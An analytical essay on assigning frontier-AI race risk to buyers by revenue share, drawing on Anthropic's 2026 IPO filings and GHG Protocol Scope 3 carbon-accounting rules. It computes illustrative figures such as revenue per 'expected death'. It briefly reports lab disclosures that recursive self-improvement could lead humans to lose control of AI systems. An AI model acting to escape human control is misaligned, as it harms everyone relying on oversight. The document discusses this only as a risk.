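# Allocating responsibility for AI race risk in proportion to each buyer's spending

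## Buyers, frontier labs and the idea of a share of the risk

Frontier labs develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their revenue comes from buyers, meaning the companies, governments and individuals that pay for the models directly or through a reseller. The labs compete to build more powerful systems quickly, and many researchers think this competition adds to the chance of a catastrophe. That added chance is the AI race risk. Buyers help fund the race, so one may reasonably ask how much of the risk each buyer is responsible for. One proposal is modeled on carbon accounting, in which a company counts some of its suppliers' emissions as its own. Under this proposal, each buyer's share of the risk equals its share of the lab's revenue.

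A bank might spend $10 million a year on one lab's models, which its programmers use to write code and its compliance staff use to get through documents. Nobody at the bank trains AI models or sits on the lab's board. One of its directors might ask how much of the lab's risk the bank is responsible for. Many real firms are in this position. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has 250 customers paying $10 million or more a year and nearly 2,000 paying at least $1 million, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026).

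### How a payment could raise the risk

The argument that the bank's money matters runs through five steps.

1. The payment adds to the lab's revenue.
2. Higher revenue leads investors to put a higher value on the lab.
3. At a higher valuation, the lab can raise more capital.
4. The capital buys computing power.
5. With more computing the lab builds stronger models sooner, its rivals hurry to keep up, and safety work has less time to catch up with either.

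Every one of these steps is open to dispute. The first is doubtful because a lab that is short of computing might sell the bank's capacity to the next customer in line. The best public evidence on the other steps is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October. A company must file this document with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public.

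Investors care about revenue. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies as the lab's biggest customers and said cuts in their AI budgets threatened its revenue just before the share sale. But valuations also move for reasons that have little to do with sales. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) put Anthropic's market value at about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading on November 19, and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. Customers' payments are very unlikely to have changed that much in nine days. Most of the price reflects what investors expect of future products, and the effect of one bank's $10 million on it would be very hard to detect.

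When a lab sells shares, a higher valuation brings in more capital. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. Each extra dollar on the price was therefore worth another $980 million. It is less clear whether the lab needed the money. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) reports that it took in $110.8 billion from financing in the first half of 2026, against $16.3 billion of revenue. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, not far below the $141.1 billion it had raised in its history. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company has spent very little. A lab with that much cash can pay for its next model without the bank, so a higher share price mostly lets its existing owners keep more of the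 company.

Anthropic's computing commitments, however, suggest that the bank's money matters less as a signal to investors than as a small part of what makes those commitments affordable. Parekh counts about $800 billion of computing that Anthropic has committed to pay for, roughly six times the cash it held in June. (Other counts are lower; an investor whom Fried quotes puts the figure at $637 billion.) Nobody signs contracts on that scale without expecting customers to cover them, so Fried calls an investment in Anthropic a bet that customers' spending will keep pace with its computing costs. A drop in that spending would affect the commitments only slowly. Many customers pay by use and can cut back at once, but the lab's obligations run for years and include minimum payments, so a bank that leaves this year will not cause any data centre to be cancelled.

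The race does consume computing. Anthropic told investors that without enough of it the company might be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Training and serving are different uses, and some of the computing that the bank pays for only answers the bank's own queries. Even so, revenue now more than covers computing costs. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, when it also made an operating profit. Investors were in effect subsidising customers in early 2025, whereas a buyer's dollar in 2026 is more likely to leave something over for the next model.

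The lab's own admissions are some of the best evidence for the last step, from faster development to higher risk. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that Anthropic concedes its success depends largely on having the best models, and that capabilities may then advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz takes the core of the business plan to be recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build their own, more powerful successors. On that reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get there, and will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic accepts that full self-improvement might make humans more likely to lose control of AI systems. However, securities law requires a company to tell investors what could go wrong, and listing a danger doesn't show how likely it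 is. Someone who expects present methods to keep advanced AI under control could accept the first four steps and still think the added risk is near zero.

Other people think that money paid to the right lab lowers the risk. Anthropic's version of this is the "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that a lab can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that labs come to compete on safety. That plan depends on paying customers. The company presents even its share sale as a step toward reducing AI's dangers, and its legal form as a public benefit corporation requires it to balance shareholders' returns against the responsible development of AI. A more general argument, which doesn't depend on trusting a particular lab, is that business customers dislike models that misbehave, so their spending rewards reliability. That seems right for everyday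 failures, but the argument is weaker for catastrophes, which would harm everyone whichever lab the bank chose.

Critics draw the opposite conclusion about Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, another frontier lab, told Nolan that many researchers believe Anthropic is the lab most likely to get everyone killed. This disagreement matters for the accounting because a share of revenue is never negative. If the bank's purchases made the world slightly safer, the proposal would still assign the bank a positive amount of risk.

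### The formula and its four premises

The proposal fits in two lines:

buyer's share = buyer's payments to the lab ÷ the lab's total revenue over the same period

buyer's allocated risk = buyer's share × total risk

The first line gives the buyer's spending share. Suppose the lab earns $50 billion a year, which makes the bank's share 0.02%. Suppose also that the lab's part in the race adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. The bank's allocated risk is then 0.02% of that percentage point, or two in a million. For a person who pays the same lab $20 a month, the allocated risk is about five in a hundred billion. All the payments together make up the lab's revenue, so the shares add up to one and the allocated risks add up to the full percentage point.

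Anyone can do this sum in a minute. Whether it means anything depends on four premises that do not appear in it.

1. The total is well defined. Somebody has to decide what counts as a catastrophe, over how many years, and compared with what other course of events the risk is "added". A race also involves several labs reacting to one another, so the bank needs a figure for its own lab's part before it can take a share of anything.
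2. The total divides into parts. Ten tonnes of carbon dioxide are ten separate tonnes, and a company can own three of them. It is much less obvious what it would be to own a small piece of the chance of one event that happens to everybody or to nobody.
3. Money is the right allocation key, that is, the right quantity by which to divide the total. The computing that each buyer uses is another candidate, and it could give a quite different ranking.
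4. The result measures responsibility. An accountant can divide any total by any key, and the division will always come out. It takes a further argument to show that the answer describes something the bank did, or something it owes.

The formula assumes that every dollar of spending contributes equally to the race, which is doubtful for some real customers. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts believe that much of this was distillation, which means querying a model a huge number of times to train another one. A dollar from a customer doing that arguably contributes far more to the race than a dollar from the bank's compliance desk.

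### Four things the number might measure

"Responsibility" can mean several things, and it is unclear which one the fourth premise refers to. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter and colleagues (2023) draw on a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish four kinds of responsibility for AI: causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) takes a similar list from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, phrased as questions: what caused the event, who is answerable for it, who is liable, and whose duty it was, or is, to act. An AI buyer's share of spending might measure any of these four kinds of responsibility.

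One is causal contribution, meaning how much the bank's payments helped bring about the outcome. This is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer, and the answer depends on how revenue leads to risk.

A bank's blameworthiness depends not only on how much it spent but also on what its managers knew, what alternatives they had and what good the purchase did. Suppose two banks each pay a lab $10 million. The managers of one read the lab's warnings about catastrophe and disregarded them. The managers of the other pressed the lab for evidence about its safety work and wrote conditions into the contract. Few people would blame the two banks equally, even though their spending shares are identical.

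Liability is a duty to bear a cost, for instance by paying into an insurance pool or a compensation fund. A legislature may have practical reasons to place this duty on a party that did nothing wrong. Many countries make employers pay for their employees' negligence for similar reasons.

The last is a duty to act in future: to question the lab, change supplier or support regulation. Here leverage may count for more than past spending. Anthropic relies on a few customers for a large part of its revenue, and Ortutay reports its warning that losing even one big customer could hurt the business. A customer that large can get a hearing that a thousand small ones cannot, so its duty may be greater than its share. *What's my role?* (2024), which deals with safety-critical AI systems, lists "unassigned" among the ways role responsibility fails, and the term describes this duty at present, since hardly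 anyone has told buyers that they have it.

A party can have some of these four without the others, though scholars disagree about how far this goes. For Porter and colleagues, causal responsibility is a necessary condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability. *What's my role?* treats it as generally necessary for moral responsibility but never sufficient, and allows that a party can bear vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution. If the bank could prove that its payments contributed nothing to the risk, it would have no moral responsibility or legal liability on the first view, but might still owe something on the second.

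An early attempt at offsetting by a private buyer shows how easily the senses are confused. In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* (March 2023), Ladish planned to spend $480 over two years on OpenAI's chatbot and decided to give $240 each to GovAI and MIRI, two organisations that work on AI governance and safety. Ladish reasoned that offsetting seemed much better than adding to a common problem and doing nothing, and that it seemed useful to notice that one is adding to it. Giving a dollar for every dollar spent looks like paying a price for harm done, but these are reasons for accepting a duty to act. They would hold equally well whether each dollar spent caused one cent of harm or ten dollars' worth.

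### The case for the proposal

The strongest argument for a spending share is that without one, nearly every buyer of AI can say it is too small to matter. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and Fried reports that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue. Most of the buyers who supplied the rest could truthfully say that the lab would hardly notice if they left. If that excuses each of them, it excuses all of them, and nobody is responsible for most of the lab's income. A spending share gives each small buyer a small part of the responsibility instead of none, and those parts add up.

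Dividing responsibility by spending also includes every buyer. A ministry, a hospital and a student with a monthly subscription each get a share calculated the same way as the bank's, and none of them can avoid it by pointing to a bigger customer. Buyers who pay the same lab the same amount get the same share, no matter how skilled their lawyers are or how warmly they speak about safety in public. This is a form of fairness, though the example of the two banks suggests that it is not the only one.

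The figures are also easy to get. The bank's finance department knows what it paid, and a lab with publicly traded shares has to publish its revenue. Working out what difference the bank's purchase made would require knowing what investors and rival labs would have done without it, and apportioning blame would require looking into motives. Two auditors with the same invoices would agree on the spending share, but they would probably disagree about cause and blame. That makes the spending share attractive as a rule for splitting a bill, and it might remain somewhat attractive even if it turned out to be a poor measure of either.

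No recognised standard allocates AI risk to buyers in this way. To put a figure in its next annual report, the bank would have to write its own rules, and it would most likely start from those companies already use for their suppliers' emissions.

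## How Scope 3 accounting assigns a supplier's emissions to its customers

Companies that count their suppliers' emissions usually use GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard* (2011). The World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development convene GHG Protocol, a partnership of businesses, governments and non-profit groups. Its rules were voluntary at first, but governments now build on them. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026), more than 40 jurisdictions are adopting, or have proposed to adopt, an international disclosure standard that relies on its methods, and California is preparing to make companies disclose their suppliers' emissions. A large bank may well already have staff who count its suppliers' emissions.

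### The three scopes

The accounting divides a company's emissions into direct and indirect. Direct emissions, or Scope 1, come from sources that the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles. Indirect emissions result from the company's activities but come from sources that somebody else owns or controls. Scope 2 covers the emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that the company buys and uses. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions in the value chain, both upstream, from what the company buys, and downstream, from what it sells.

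A bank's Scope 1 emissions include those from the gas boiler in its head office, its Scope 2 emissions include those from generating the building's electricity, and its Scope 3 emissions include those from the mill that makes its paper. According to the GHG Protocol, a company has control over its direct emissions (Scope 1) and influence over its indirect ones (Scopes 2 and 3).

Scope 3 has 15 categories, ranging from business travel to the emissions that a bank finances through its investments. Category 1, purchased goods and services, covers emissions from the extraction of raw materials up to the moment the buyer receives the product ("cradle to gate"). The bank's AI subscription already falls under this category for carbon accounting, so the bank would report the emissions from supplying the service, including those from powering the data centres that answer its queries.

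### Four ways to count a purchase

GHG Protocol's *Technical Guidance for Calculating Scope 3 Emissions* (2013) offers four methods for Category 1. A company applies one of them to each purchase and adds up the results.

| Method | Calculation | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-specific | quantity bought × the supplier's emissions per unit | the supplier |
| Hybrid | the supplier's own emissions for the product + emissions from materials, transport and waste | the supplier, with industry averages filling the gaps |
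| Average-data | quantity bought × industry-average emissions per unit | purchasing records and a public database |
| Spend-based | money spent × industry-average emissions per dollar | purchasing records and an economic model |

The supplier-specific method is the simplest to follow. In the guidance's made-up example, a builder buys 200,000 kg of cement from a supplier that emits 0.15 kg of CO2e for every kilogram it sells. (CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, is a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale.) The cement accounts for 30,000 kg of CO2e. The builder does the same calculation for plaster, paint, timber and concrete, and gets a total of 145,000 kg for all five materials.

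The hybrid method exists because few suppliers know that much about their products. In another example from the guidance, a company buys 12,000 T-shirts to print designs on. Its supplier can report 3,000 kg of emissions from its own electricity and gas and 50 kg from its waste, but has no figures for growing and processing the cotton. The company fills the gap with a database average of 5.6 kg per shirt, or 67,200 kg, for a total of 70,250 kg. Under the average-data method, it would have multiplied 12,000 shirts by the database's full figure of 6 kg and reported 72,000 kg. The two totals are close because most of the hybrid figure is also an industry average.

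The spend-based method is the fallback for a company that knows only what it paid. Its emission factors come from models that take a whole country's emissions and distribute them among industries according to the flows of money between them. The result is a quantity of emissions per dollar of an industry's revenue. GHG Protocol gives paper mills as an illustration, at 1,520 tonnes of CO2e per $1 million. If the bank buys $250,000 of paper straight from a mill, the sum is:

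$250,000 × 1,520 tonnes ÷ $1,000,000 = 380 tonnes

If the bank negotiates a 20% discount on the same paper, its figure falls to 304 tonnes, although no mill has burned any less fuel. If it chooses a fancier brand at twice the original price, the figure rises to 760 tonnes. If it moves its order to a mill that runs on hydropower and charges the original price, the figure stays at 380 tonnes. GHG Protocol warns that assuming a linear relation between money and emissions gives "only indicative results", because the models don't distinguish between products of different value within one industry. It also warns that companies will find it hard to show the results of their efforts to cut emissions.

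The method is still useful for a first estimate because it covers the entire economy, costs little and needs no cooperation from suppliers. The GHG Protocol recommends that companies start with rough data like this to find their largest sources of emissions, then collect better data on those.

A supplier's own emissions figure is more specific than an industry average, but GHG Protocol cautions that it may be less accurate. One reason is that suppliers often know only a factory's total emissions and have to estimate each product's share.

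### Dividing one supplier's total

Money can enter the calculation in another way at this point, and it is easy to confuse with the spend-based method. Suppose the paper mill has measured its emissions, including those of its own suppliers, and found a total of 40,000 tonnes. It sold $50 million of paper in the same year. The bank's $250,000 is 0.5% of those sales, so the bank's part is 200 tonnes:

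customer's allocated emissions = supplier's total emissions × customer's purchases ÷ supplier's total sales

Both calculations use the bank's invoice. The 380 tonnes are what an average paper mill emits for that much revenue, while the 200 tonnes are the bank's share of what this mill emitted. If the mill halves its emissions, the bank's share falls to 100 tonnes, but the spend-based figure doesn't change until somebody updates the industry model. If the mill raises all its prices by a tenth, the spend-based figure rises by a tenth unless the bank corrects for inflation. The bank's share of emissions stays the same because its bill and the mill's sales have both grown by a tenth.

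The bank's share can also change for reasons unrelated to the bank. If the mill's other customers start paying more for their paper and the mill's emissions stay at 40,000 tonnes, the bank's allocation shrinks even though its order is the same.

The AI proposal is modeled on dividing one supplier's total among its customers. It uses the same formula, with the lab's part of the race risk in place of the mill's tonnes, and this gives the bank 0.02% of a percentage point. Critics are right that the spend-based figure of 380 tonnes is crude. Their objection to industry averages doesn't apply to the AI proposal, which starts from a particular lab's total, but allocating that total has other weaknesses.

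### Physical and economic allocation

Allocation means dividing the emissions of one facility or other system among its products. The GHG Protocol advises companies to avoid it where they can, because it adds uncertainty and can be badly wrong when a supplier's products differ widely. A company should first ask whether the supplier has emissions figures for the specific product. If not, the supplier might meter each production line separately, or engineers might model how much energy each product needs.

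If none of this is possible, the company has to pick an allocation key. Physical allocation divides the total emissions in proportion to a quantity such as mass, volume, energy content or number of units. Economic allocation divides them in proportion to market value. The company should choose whichever best reflects how making the product causes emissions, and the GHG Protocol's decision tree puts physical keys ahead of economic ones. For freight, the right key depends on which limit the vehicle reaches first. Ships tend to run out of space, so volume is a sensible key, whereas trucks tend to reach their weight limit, so mass is more suitable.

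Allocating emissions by revenue can mislead when prices reflect something other than the cost of production. For example, the mill might make 10,000 tonnes each of a plain and a branded paper, using the same machines and energy, and sell the branded paper for twice as much. If making both papers emits 30,000 tonnes of CO2e, allocating by mass assigns 15,000 tonnes to each. Allocating by revenue assigns 20,000 tonnes to the branded paper and 10,000 to the plain paper, even though producing each emits the same amount. In such cases, GHG Protocol recommends allocating by a physical measure such as mass.

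A service often has no obvious mass or volume, which makes economic allocation more tempting. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of a physical measure would be the computing that each customer's queries use. That would probably track the carbon from serving those queries quite well. It is much less clear that it would track a customer's contribution to the race, because the money left over after serving the queries helps pay for the next model.

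Under any key, the shares should add up to 100 percent of the system's emissions, and everyone should use the same key for the same system. Otherwise some emissions go unreported or are counted twice. If the buyers of the plain paper divide by revenue and the buyers of the branded paper divide by mass, they report 10,000 and 15,000 tonnes, which leaves 5,000 of the mill's 30,000 tonnes unreported. If each group uses the other key, they report a total of 35,000 tonnes, 5,000 more than the mill emitted. Customers who can choose their own key have a reason to choose the one that assigns them the fewest emissions.

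The shares assigned by an allocation key can add up to 100 percent even if the key is wrong, for paper or for AI risk. Dividing by mass and dividing by revenue both account for all 30,000 tonnes, but their results for each paper differ by 5,000 tonnes. The GHG Protocol therefore advises companies with a choice of methods to calculate the range of possible results before choosing one, and to disclose that range where it applies.

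### Why one tonne appears in several inventories

The 100 percent rule applies to the outputs of a single system. It does not apply along a supply chain, where GHG Protocol expects several companies to count the same emissions. An example in GHG Protocol's guidance follows some coal from the mine to the electricity grid. Mining and transporting the coal emits 5 tonnes, and burning it in a power station emits 100. A utility buys the electricity, uses a tenth of it and sells the rest. The three companies report the following, in tonnes of CO2e:

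| Company | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | All scopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal company | 5 | 0 | 100 | 105 |
| Power generator | 100 | 0 | 5 | 105 |
| Utility | 0 | 10 | 95 | 105 |

The three inventories add up to 315 tonnes, but only 105 tonnes were emitted. Anyone who buys the utility's remaining electricity and keeps an inventory will count some of those emissions again.

The overlap is deliberate. The GHG Protocol gives the example of an electrical appliance, whose emissions can appear in the inventories of the power generator, the user, the manufacturer and the retailer. The generator can switch to a cleaner fuel, the user can run the appliance less wastefully, the manufacturer can redesign it and the retailer can stock a better one. Assigning the emissions to only one of them would leave the other three with no reason to act. Because of the overlap, companies' Scope 3 figures must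 not be added together to find a region's emissions. Scope 1 figures don't have this problem because the rules prevent two companies from counting the same emission under Scope 1.

The paper mill's customers can divide all of its emissions among themselves, and the mill still reports its direct emissions in full, with no deduction for the bank's 200 tonnes. On the same model, a buyer's share of AI risk would not reduce the lab's. The AI proposal's formula obscures this because it assigns all of the lab's risk to its buyers, which might suggest that none is left for the lab.

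Resellers also complicate the sum. A software company might pay the lab for access to a model, build the model into a product and sell that product to the bank. Under Scope 3 rules, both the software company and the bank would count the emissions behind the model. Shares of the lab's revenue add up to one only across its direct customers, so a scheme that also covers indirect buyers must either split each direct customer's share between that customer and its buyers or accept double counting.

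### The 2026 revision

GHG Protocol is now rewriting the rules. Its March progress update, *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026), sets out the drafts of a 65-member technical working group. One proposal, Revision A1, would make companies report emissions separately by the type of data used to calculate them, so readers could see how much of a total came from spend-based estimates. The proposal had 80% support in the group, which has not settled how to classify the data.

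Revision B1, which had 87% support, would require companies to report at least 95% of their required Scope 3 emissions. At present, a company may leave out an activity if it discloses and justifies the omission, and some have left out whole categories, arguing that they had little influence over them. Under the revision, that argument could no longer justify omitting more than 5% of required emissions. A company would also have to estimate all of its required emissions, at least roughly, to show that its omissions were within the limit.

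The best argument for a spending share is that having little influence should not by itself exempt a buyer from being counted, and the principle behind Revision B1 is close to this. But the 5% allowance lets companies leave out minor sources. A bank's AI subscriptions might fall well within the allowance for carbon, but the bank could not assume the same for AI risk, because the frontier labs might be the source of nearly all the risk it would have to report.

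Revision A8 is the most relevant to the proposal. It would stop a customer from allocating part of a supplier's company-wide emissions to a purchase, unless the supplier is "homogeneous", with fairly uniform emissions throughout its operations. For example, if a firm runs factories and also sells professional advice, its average emissions per dollar would be too high for the advice and too low for the factory goods. The working group gave this revision 91% support.

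The draft makes an exception for overheads such as lighting, corporate services, and research and development (R&D). Their emissions do not belong to any one product, so even a diversified supplier's customer could take a share of them.

A frontier lab sells chat subscriptions, coding tools and direct access to its models, and a dollar spent on one may add more to race risk than a dollar spent on another. If that makes the lab diversified, dividing its total risk by its revenue is the kind of calculation that Revision A8 would forbid for carbon. A defender of the proposal could reply that most of the race risk comes from developing the next model, which is R&D that doesn't belong to any single product on sale today. This is a good reply, and the exception for overheads is probably the strongest support that the carbon rules offer the proposal.

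However, the overheads in the draft are items that product carbon footprints typically leave out. In the AI case, overhead would be most of the total, so nearly the entire calculation would depend on the exception. Permission to allocate R&D also doesn't settle which allocation key to use.

None of these revisions is in force. The percentages come from votes in the working group, and the Independent Standards Board, which must approve the text, had approved only the release of the update. In its July 2026 plan, GHG Protocol merged the Scope 3 work into a new corporate standard, which it expects to publish jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. It estimates that a consultation draft will come out in the second quarter of 2027 and the final text in the fourth quarter of 2028. Until the final text is published, companies will continue to use the 2011 standard.

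Under the same plan, the working group is to consider phasing out, limiting or removing the spend-based method. That would affect the bank's 380 tonnes but not its 200 tonnes. The plan also raises the possibility of more prescriptive allocation rules, but it does not propose ending allocation by revenue.

### What an inventory is for

According to the GHG Protocol, a Scope 3 inventory is mainly meant to help a company find where in its value chain it can cut emissions most. National Grid, an electricity and gas company, found from its inventory that customers' use of the products it sold was by far its largest Scope 3 source, which helped it focus its plans. Companies also use inventories to set targets and track progress, to report to investors and the public, and to put pressure on suppliers. Abengoa, an engineering company, required all of its suppliers to set up emissions reporting for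 the products it bought from them.

A rough number can be good enough for these purposes. A company that finds 60% of its emissions come from steel should talk to its steelmakers, even if the true figure is 50%. A number that decides how much somebody owes has to be more accurate, because an error of that size moves money from one party to another.

GHG Protocol designed the standard for comparing one company's emissions over time, not for comparing different companies. Two companies' Scope 3 totals may differ only because the companies used different methods or have different structures. The AI proposal, however, is largely meant for comparing buyers. It would hold the bank responsible for more of the risk than a hospital, and for less than a software company that spends ten times as much as the bank.

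The standard's objectives and listed business goals do not include assigning blame. The closest term is "accountability", which GHG Protocol uses when discussing public disclosure and supply chain management. The standard mentions lawsuits as a risk that a company might want to know about. The AI proposal therefore needs another basis for the moral meaning of "responsibility".

GHG Protocol defines indirect emissions as "a consequence of the activities of the reporting company", and the March update goes further, describing all required Scope 3 emissions as "incurred or caused to sustain" the company's operations. But the calculation does not show that a customer caused the emissions assigned to it. The bank's 200 tonnes came from dividing one number by another, without checking whether the mill would have made less paper without the bank's order. GHG Protocol has separate methods for estimating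 what difference a project makes, and its plan for the new standard includes working out how those methods relate to inventories. The plan also calls for wording that explains the intended and unintended uses of inventory figures.

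## Calculating a buyer's share of a frontier lab's risk

Anthropic's share sale provides real figures for the formula. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, updated the company's accounts through the end of September. Those accounts and the company's disclosures about its customers are enough to calculate shares for the bank and the person with a $20 subscription.

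### Who pays Anthropic

More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 30, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, puts their combined payments at $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue in that period. About 40 million smaller customers paid the other 26%.

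If $26.1 billion is 74% of the total, the total is about $35.3 billion. This matches the quarterly accounts, in which Anthropic took in $2.04 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $35.28 billion in all.

The average large customer therefore paid about $2.2 million and the average small one about $230, close to the $240 annual price of a basic Claude subscription. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) confirms that the five largest customers accounted for a quarter of revenue. Their share came to $8.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion each on average, although Sacra notes that no single customer exceeded 10% of revenue.

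### The calculation

Dividing each payment by the year's revenue gives the spending shares:

bank: $10 million ÷ $35.28 billion = 0.028%

subscriber: $240 ÷ $35.28 billion = 0.0000000068, or about seven billionths

The next step needs a figure for the total risk, and nobody has a reliable one. Purely for illustration, suppose that Anthropic's part in the race adds a 1% chance that all eight billion people die. Multiplying the chance by the number of deaths gives the *expected deaths*, the average toll if the same gamble could be repeated many times:

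1% × 8 billion = 80 million expected deaths

$35.28 billion ÷ 80 million = $441 of revenue per expected death

At that rate, the bank's $10 million corresponds to about 22,700 expected deaths and the subscriber's $240 to about 0.5. An average top-five buyer, with 5% of revenue, has a share of four million expected deaths. Whether such a risk can be divided among buyers at all is a separate question.

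The estimate of half a death for a chatbot subscription follows almost entirely from the assumed 1% total risk. The customer data determine how buyers compare with one another. The bank's share is about 42,000 times the subscriber's because it pays about 42,000 times as much, and that ratio would be the same if the total risk were one in a million.

### How far the rate moves

The $441 rate is calculated from one lab's risk and one year of that lab's revenue. Other pairings of risk and revenue can be computed just as easily, and some are easier to justify.

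| Total risk | Revenue that shares it | Revenue per expected death |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Anthropic, calendar year 2025: $4.6 billion | $57 |
| 1% | Anthropic, year to September 2026: $35.3 billion | $440 |
| 1% | Anthropic, 2023 to September 2026: $38.3 billion | $480 |
| 1% | Anthropic and OpenAI, year to September 2026: about $62 billion | $780 |
| 1% | Anthropic, annualized rate in October 2026: $80 billion | $1,000 |
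| 1% | Anthropic, 2023 to September 2030, if it earns $80 billion a year from now on: $358 billion | $4,500 |

**Period.** Using Anthropic's lifetime revenue instead of its revenue for the latest twelve months hardly changes the result, because 92% of the lifetime total came in those twelve months. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives $41 million for 2023, the first year of commercial sales, and $386 million for 2024. Using calendar 2025, the last full financial year, would raise the bank's $10 million from 0.028% of revenue to 0.22%. A company following normal reporting habits might well choose that year.

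Future revenue matters more than past revenue. If the 1% is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe before the end of the decade, customers who pay in 2029 also help fund the race, so this year's customers should not bear responsibility for all of the risk. If the lab earns $80 billion a year, as the table assumes, counting later customers cuts the risk assigned to each dollar to about a tenth. But nobody knows what the lab will earn, so a buyer's share for 2026 would remain provisional for years.

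Annualized revenue, or *run rate*, is a poor basis for allocation, though it is a convenient measure for a business that grows this quickly. It scales a short period's sales up to a year, and the $80 billion in the table is Sacra's estimate of it. Companies have a lot of freedom in how they calculate it. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's figure at $50 billion, when earlier reports had implied about $70 billion. That correction alone would have raised the shares of OpenAI's customers by 40%. Run rates also treat the latest level of sales as if it had lasted a year. Anthropic's was above $9 billion around the end of 2025, but its revenue for that year was about half that.

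The rate depends on whether the 1% belongs to one lab or to the industry. OpenAI reported revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion for the second, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its growth rates imply around $27 billion over the twelve months to September, with some guesswork about the end of 2025. If the 1% belongs to both labs together, the rate rises to about $780. Adding Google, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese labs would raise it further, but most of them do not report AI revenue separately.

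An industry-wide rate suits a race among labs. It also avoids an odd result of the single-lab calculation, in which the lab with less revenue has the higher risk per dollar if two labs are assigned the same 1% risk. A start-up with only $100 million of sales and the same part in the race would have a rate of $1.25 per expected death, mainly because investors were paying for nearly everything. The drawback of an industry-wide rate is that it treats a dollar paid to the most careful lab the same as a dollar paid to the most reckless one.

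Expert estimates of the danger differ even more than the possible denominators. In the tournament reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), forecasters with strong track records gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI specialists gave 3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked researchers for the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within a hundred years. The median answer was 5% and the mean 14.4%. Both surveys are several years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so the respondents may now think differently.

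If the probability is 0.38% instead of 1%, Anthropic's rate for the year is $1,160 per expected death. At 5% it is $88, and at 14.4% it is $31. The last two figures are too low even if those probabilities are right, because the calculation treats permanent loss of power as equivalent to eight billion deaths.

All three figures also divide experts' estimates of the danger from all AI over most of a century by one lab's revenue for one year, which assigns that year's customers responsibility for everyone else's purchases too. A consistent calculation would use the whole industry's revenue over the whole period. If frontier labs earned $500 billion a year for 20 years, a 5% risk would come to $25,000 per expected death, nearly 300 times the $88. The $500 billion and the 20 years are guesses, but any version of the calculation needs guesses like these.

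None of this changes the relative shares of one lab's customers. But a bank deciding how much to spend to make up for its share needs the absolute figure, and two reasonable accountants might reach figures that differ by a factor of several hundred.

### Sales through cloud marketplaces

A lab's revenue depends partly on how it counts sales made through other companies. Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company that already rents computing from Amazon can buy Claude through the same account, and Amazon keeps a fee. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue, which accountants call *gross* reporting. Under *net* reporting, it would count only what was left after the fee.

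Suppose half of the year's sales went through marketplaces and the fee was 15%. Net revenue would be $32.6 billion. A bank that paid Anthropic $10 million directly would have a 0.031% share. A bank that paid the same amount through a marketplace would have a 0.026% share, because only $8.5 million would reach Anthropic. Under the gross method, each bank's share would be 0.028%.

Gross revenue is probably the safer figure for Anthropic's customers, provided nobody counts the fee again as part of Amazon's share. Net revenue, which excludes the fee, looks like the better measure of what the lab has to spend, but the fee still goes to companies in the AI race. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing and compete with it, and they may well spend the fee on data centres.

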